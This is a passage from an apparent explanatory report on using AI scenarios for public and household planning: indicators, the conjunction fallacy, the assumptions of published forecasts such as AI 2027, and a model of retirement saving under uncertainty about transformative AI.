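| Pay doesn't fall by the date | 5% | Slow-only |

A weaker indicator might appear in 50% of fast worlds and 40% of slow ones. Seeing it would raise the probability of a fast world only to 24%, and not seeing it would lower the probability only to 17%. The ministry would keep the mixed plan either way, so officials needn't pay anyone to collect the indicator for this decision.

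Without a date, the ministry could never conclude that the fall had failed to happen, and might keep paying for the mixed plan indefinitely. The calculation also assumes that the fast-only plan costs the same whenever the ministry adopts it. If the new tax took three years to introduce and wages collapsed in two, even a perfect indicator would come too late. In that case, a planner should look for an earlier sign, or do the slow parts of the work before any sign appears.

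Published scenarios can supply ready-made indicators. Hobbs and colleagues based their scenarios on information up to October 2025. Their "Progress Stalls" scenario assumed that AI capabilities would double from their level at that time and then stop. This gave a figure of 4 hours for programming tasks in mid-2030, implying a starting point of about 2 hours. According to the Government Office for Science, the testing organisation METR had measured about 12 hours by February 2026, the month the OECD published the paper. A ministry that had chosen "Progress Stalls" as its conservative scenario would have needed to reconsider almost immediately.

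That doesn't refute every part of the scenario. METR's measurement covers software tasks at a 50% success rate, and the Government Office for Science warns that it doesn't imply AI systems can work as independently on other tasks. Progress could also stop at the new level. But a planner who includes a stall as one case now has to start it from what AI systems can do in late 2026 and update that starting point whenever the systems improve.

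### Why a convincing story is less likely

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. A second group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would then suspend relations. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high. But the two events together can't be more probable than the suspension alone, because every future that contains both also contains the suspension. The invasion made the suspension easier to imagine by giving a reason for it.

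Scenario writers face this problem with every detail they add. Suppose officials think there is a 30% chance that AI will automate most office work by 2032. They write a scenario in which this happens, an American company leads (80% likely if it does), wage-tax revenue falls by a third (50%), and parliament responds by taxing computing (40%). Each percentage takes the earlier events as given, so the probability of the whole story is

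0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 4.8%

Readers may well find the full story more believable than its first sentence, which is six times as likely.

The officials can recover much of the lost probability by removing details their decision doesn't need. If the contribution rate would be the same whichever country's company led, they can leave out the company, which raises the probability to 6%. The government would choose whether to tax computing, so the tax belongs among the plans, not in the scenario. Removing the tax as well raises the probability to 15%, which is more than enough to justify a cheap precaution.

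But a scenario with no details is hard to use. Someone who imagines a particular accountant losing her job in March may notice that she will stop paying her mortgage before she stops paying tax, and that the ministry's fund has invested in mortgages. The officials can write a detailed story to find such connections, then leave out most of the details when they estimate probabilities.

### What published scenarios hold fixed

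The ministry can use existing scenarios instead of writing its own, but it needs to know their assumptions. Two of the best-known accounts of AI's near future appeared in April 2025 and seem to contradict each other. *AI 2027* is a month-by-month story that ends with superintelligence. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI with electricity and the internet, and argues that AI's economic effects will take decades to arrive because people and organisations adopt new methods slowly.

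| Work | Largely fixed | Allowed to vary | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Money and chips keep flowing to AI companies; the rivalry between the United States and China continues | How much AI speeds up AI research; whether developers slow down near the end | One detailed story with two endings |
| *AI as Normal Technology* | People stay in control of AI; organisations limit how quickly it spreads | How quickly AI methods improve | An argued forecast |
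| Hobbs and colleagues | Different abilities keep improving at about the same rates relative to one another | The overall pace of progress | Four scenarios without probabilities |
| Government Office for Science | The British government does nothing new | Capability, access, security, adoption, jobs and global cooperation | Five scenarios without probabilities |

Narayanan and Kapoor think a method can improve quickly in the laboratory while hospitals and banks take years to reorganize their work around it, so their account is conservative about institutions more than about technology. It rests on how earlier technologies spread, which makes it a reasonable basis for forecasting how fast accountants will lose their jobs. But it also assumes that people will stay in control of AI, so it is a poor guide to how much to worry about losing that control. Narayanan and Kapoor argue for this assumption,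 but a safety planner still has to consider what would happen if they were wrong.

A safety planner can use *AI 2027* to work out which safeguards would be ready in time, even though measurable progress in 2025 was slower than the story predicted. It is much less suitable as the ministry's central forecast. As a story, it had to give every event a definite date, and its dates for the most important systems were somewhat earlier than its writers' own median estimates.

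The official scenarios leave out this kind of detail, but they depend heavily on a few technical choices. Hobbs and colleagues start from evidence that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months. In their slower scenario, each doubling takes 30% longer than the last, and in their fastest, each happens 10% faster. The next table shows the effect over five years, assuming that the first doubling takes seven months and that "10% faster" means 10% less time.

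| Assumption | Growth in task length over five years |
|---|---|
| Doubles once and stops | 2 times |
| Each doubling takes 30% longer | about 29 times |
| Doubling time stays at seven months | about 380 times |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | about 360,000 times |

The scenario in the last row has a mathematical singularity, because its shrinking doubling times add up to only 7/(1 − 0.9) = 70 months. The scenario ends about ten months before that point. Hobbs and colleagues report the result only as "more than one month" for most kinds of task. This is sensible, because the exact number is meaningless by then. But a reader who sees the four scenarios side by side could easily assume they are evenly spaced.

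The scenarios in a report are also not necessarily equally likely. Hobbs and colleagues gave no probabilities for theirs, and neither did the Government Office for Science. When Hobbs and colleagues asked experts what they expected by 2030, the answers mostly matched the scenarios in which progress slows or continues, though the experts considered a much wider range plausible. The five scenarios in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* range from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion. The centre chose them to be "thought-provoking" and "diverse" as well as plausible, so the fact that there are five is no reason to give each a 20% probability.

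The British scenarios show how much selection happens before publication. For the first set, developed in 2023, the Government Office for Science team identified five major uncertainties and described two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. The team removed those that seemed incoherent, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 set has six uncertainties because the team separated AI's effect on jobs from how widely people use it. This is an improvement for the ministry, since a country could adopt AI everywhere and keep most of its jobs, or lose many jobs in a few heavily automated industries. By contrast, the World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs by 2030* (2026) describes four scenarios that differ in two factors, AI advancement and workforce readiness. Four scenarios are easier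 to remember, but a finance ministry would also want scenarios that differ in who owns the machines.

One of the British scenarios, "Transformation Economy", is especially relevant to pensions. In it, AI pushes people out of most work, and much of the profit goes abroad. A ministry's plan to replace its wage tax with a tax on domestic profits would fail in that world, though it might work well in a country that hosts the leading AI companies. The scenario leaves out new British policies so that officials can see what their own plan would change. That omission also makes it a poor forecast of Britain in 2030, since the government would presumably respond.

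The six British uncertainties don't include whether property rights survive, and the scenarios end in 2030, thirty-one years before today's thirty-year-olds reach sixty-five. The ministry could use the scenarios to test its next few budgets, but it would have to add its own scenarios covering property rights and the decades after 2030.

### Saving for a retirement that may not come

Households face a small version of the ministry's problem when they decide how much to save. The following analysis of how the assumptions affect the answer is not financial advice.

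In *Planning for the End of the Era*, Fox (2011) pointed out that people who expected a singularity drew opposite conclusions about their savings. Those who expected accelerating growth could invest heavily to profit from it, or save nothing because everyone would soon be rich. Those who thought the world after a singularity was unknowable saw no reason to believe money would mean anything there. Employees of the Singularity Institute, which worked on making superintelligence safe, had no retirement plan and focused on that work instead. Fox warned that conservative strategies "also carry risk" and suggested dividing resources between ordinary investments, a range of technology investments, and donations to research on improving humanity's long-term prospects, but he didn't say how much should go to each.

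Denkenberger (2025), in *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, suggested estimating the probability that transformative AI will not have arrived by the time you plan to retire, and saving that percentage of what you would normally save. Someone who puts the probability at 60% would save 60% of the normal amount. He reasoned that if transformative AI does arrive, it might kill everyone or make everyone extremely wealthy, and savings wouldn't matter in either case. He called this a simplification and thought the right amount might be somewhat higher.

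A small model can test the rule. Suppose a person has wealth W to divide between working life and retirement, earns no interest, and saves s. With probability p, transformative AI hasn't arrived and the person lives on s. Otherwise the savings make no difference. If each doubling of spending brings the same increase in wellbeing, which economists call logarithmic utility, the person wants to maximise

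ln(W − s) + p ln(s)

At the best choice, moving one more dollar into savings costs as much wellbeing now as it is expected to bring later, so 1/(W − s) = p/s, which gives

s = pW/(1 + p)

If AI certainly won't arrive, p is 1 and the person saves half of W, the normal amount in this model. If p is 0.6, the person saves 0.375W, which is 75% of the normal amount rather than 60%.

| Chance that AI hasn't arrived | Denkenberger's rule | Best saving in the model |
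|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 33% |
| 40% | 40% | 57% |
| 60% | 60% | 75% |
| 80% | 80% | 89% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The rule recommends too little here because it leaves out how the value of money changes. As a person saves less, each dollar left for retirement becomes more valuable and each extra dollar of present spending becomes less valuable, which limits how far savings should fall. The Center for Retirement Research's *How Much Should People Save?* estimates that a typical American household needs to save about 15% of its earnings. Applying the two percentages to that figure would give 9% of earnings under the rule and about 11% under the model.

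However, most households don't live only on savings when they retire. The Center for Retirement Research suggests a typical household should get about a third of its retirement income from a savings plan. The model can reflect this by giving the person 100 to divide and a pension of 50. If AI certainly won't arrive, the best saving is 25, which leaves 75 to spend in each period. If p is 0.6 and savings are useless otherwise, the best saving falls to about 6, a quarter of the normal amount. The pension keeps the person out of poverty in the ordinary future, so they can afford to spend more now. For this person, Denkenberger's rule recommends saving far too much, so whether the rule leads to too much saving or too much spending depends on the pension.

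Both versions assume that savings never matter after transformative AI arrives, which people who want to hedge dispute. An extra dollar of savings will make little difference if the gains reach everyone, and none if everyone dies. But AI could also end wages and pensions while leaving the owners of capital rich. Savings would then matter more than ever, so on this argument a saver should give that future extra weight. Suppose the 40% chance of transformative AI consists of a 20% chance that savings don't matter and a 20% chance that the saver has only savings to live on.

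| What the saver expects | Best saving | Share of normal |
|---|---|---|
| No transformative AI before retirement | 25 | 100% |
| 40% chance of AI, and savings never matter if it arrives | 6 | 25% |
| 20% chance that savings don't matter, 20% chance of living on savings alone | 30 | 119% |
| The same, but property survives in only half of the unequal futures | 22 | 88% |

A one-in-five chance of an unequal transition is enough to raise the best amount to save from a quarter of normal to more than normal, so believing in a singularity is not necessarily a reason to stop saving. This result depends on logarithmic utility, under which having nothing is infinitely bad. If a basic income of 25 replaced the person's pension in the unequal future, the best amount to save would be about 21, or 86% of normal.

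The prospect of very large investment returns is a weaker reason to save than people often expect. For someone living on savings alone with logarithmic utility, multiplying the return by R changes wellbeing from ln(s) to ln(R) + ln(s), where s is the amount saved. The extra term is the same however much the person saved, so the higher return is no reason to save more. This applies even to the thousandfold rise in AI shares that some investors think could happen during a singularity, and which they take as a reason to save as much as possible. The decision depends instead on how likely people are to need the money and still own it.

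The hedge fails if the household loses its shares. A household would need them most if people had lost their economic importance, but courts or governments might then stop protecting small shareholders, as in the dispute over property between Assadi and his critics. If property survives in only half of the unequal futures, the best saving falls from 30 to 22. If the household thinks property would almost never survive, the best saving returns to about 6. People who expect abundance object separately that a modest sum would probably be enough to live well on after a singularity, and that owning a whole planet would hardly be better than owning half of one. This is a good argument against trying to become a trillionaire, but it is less reassuring to someone who might have no savings at all.

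Saving too little is easier to correct than the two-period model implies, as long as the saver keeps earning. A thirty-year-old who puts the probability at 60% this year can revise that estimate next year, and Denkenberger expected many of his readers to do so. His main exception was people who expect AI to take their jobs soon, because they may have only a few years left to save. For them, a fall in pay or hiring in their occupation is a better indicator than any forecast of AGI.

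Savers can also look for choices that work in several futures. For example, a worker whose employer matches retirement contributions dollar for dollar can take the match without deciding whether a singularity is coming. American retirement accounts often charge a 10% penalty on early withdrawals, which can discourage people who doubt that they will ever retire. But with the match, a worker who puts in $1,000 has $2,000 in the account, or $1,800 after the penalty and before income tax, provided the worker has stayed long enough to keep the employer's share.
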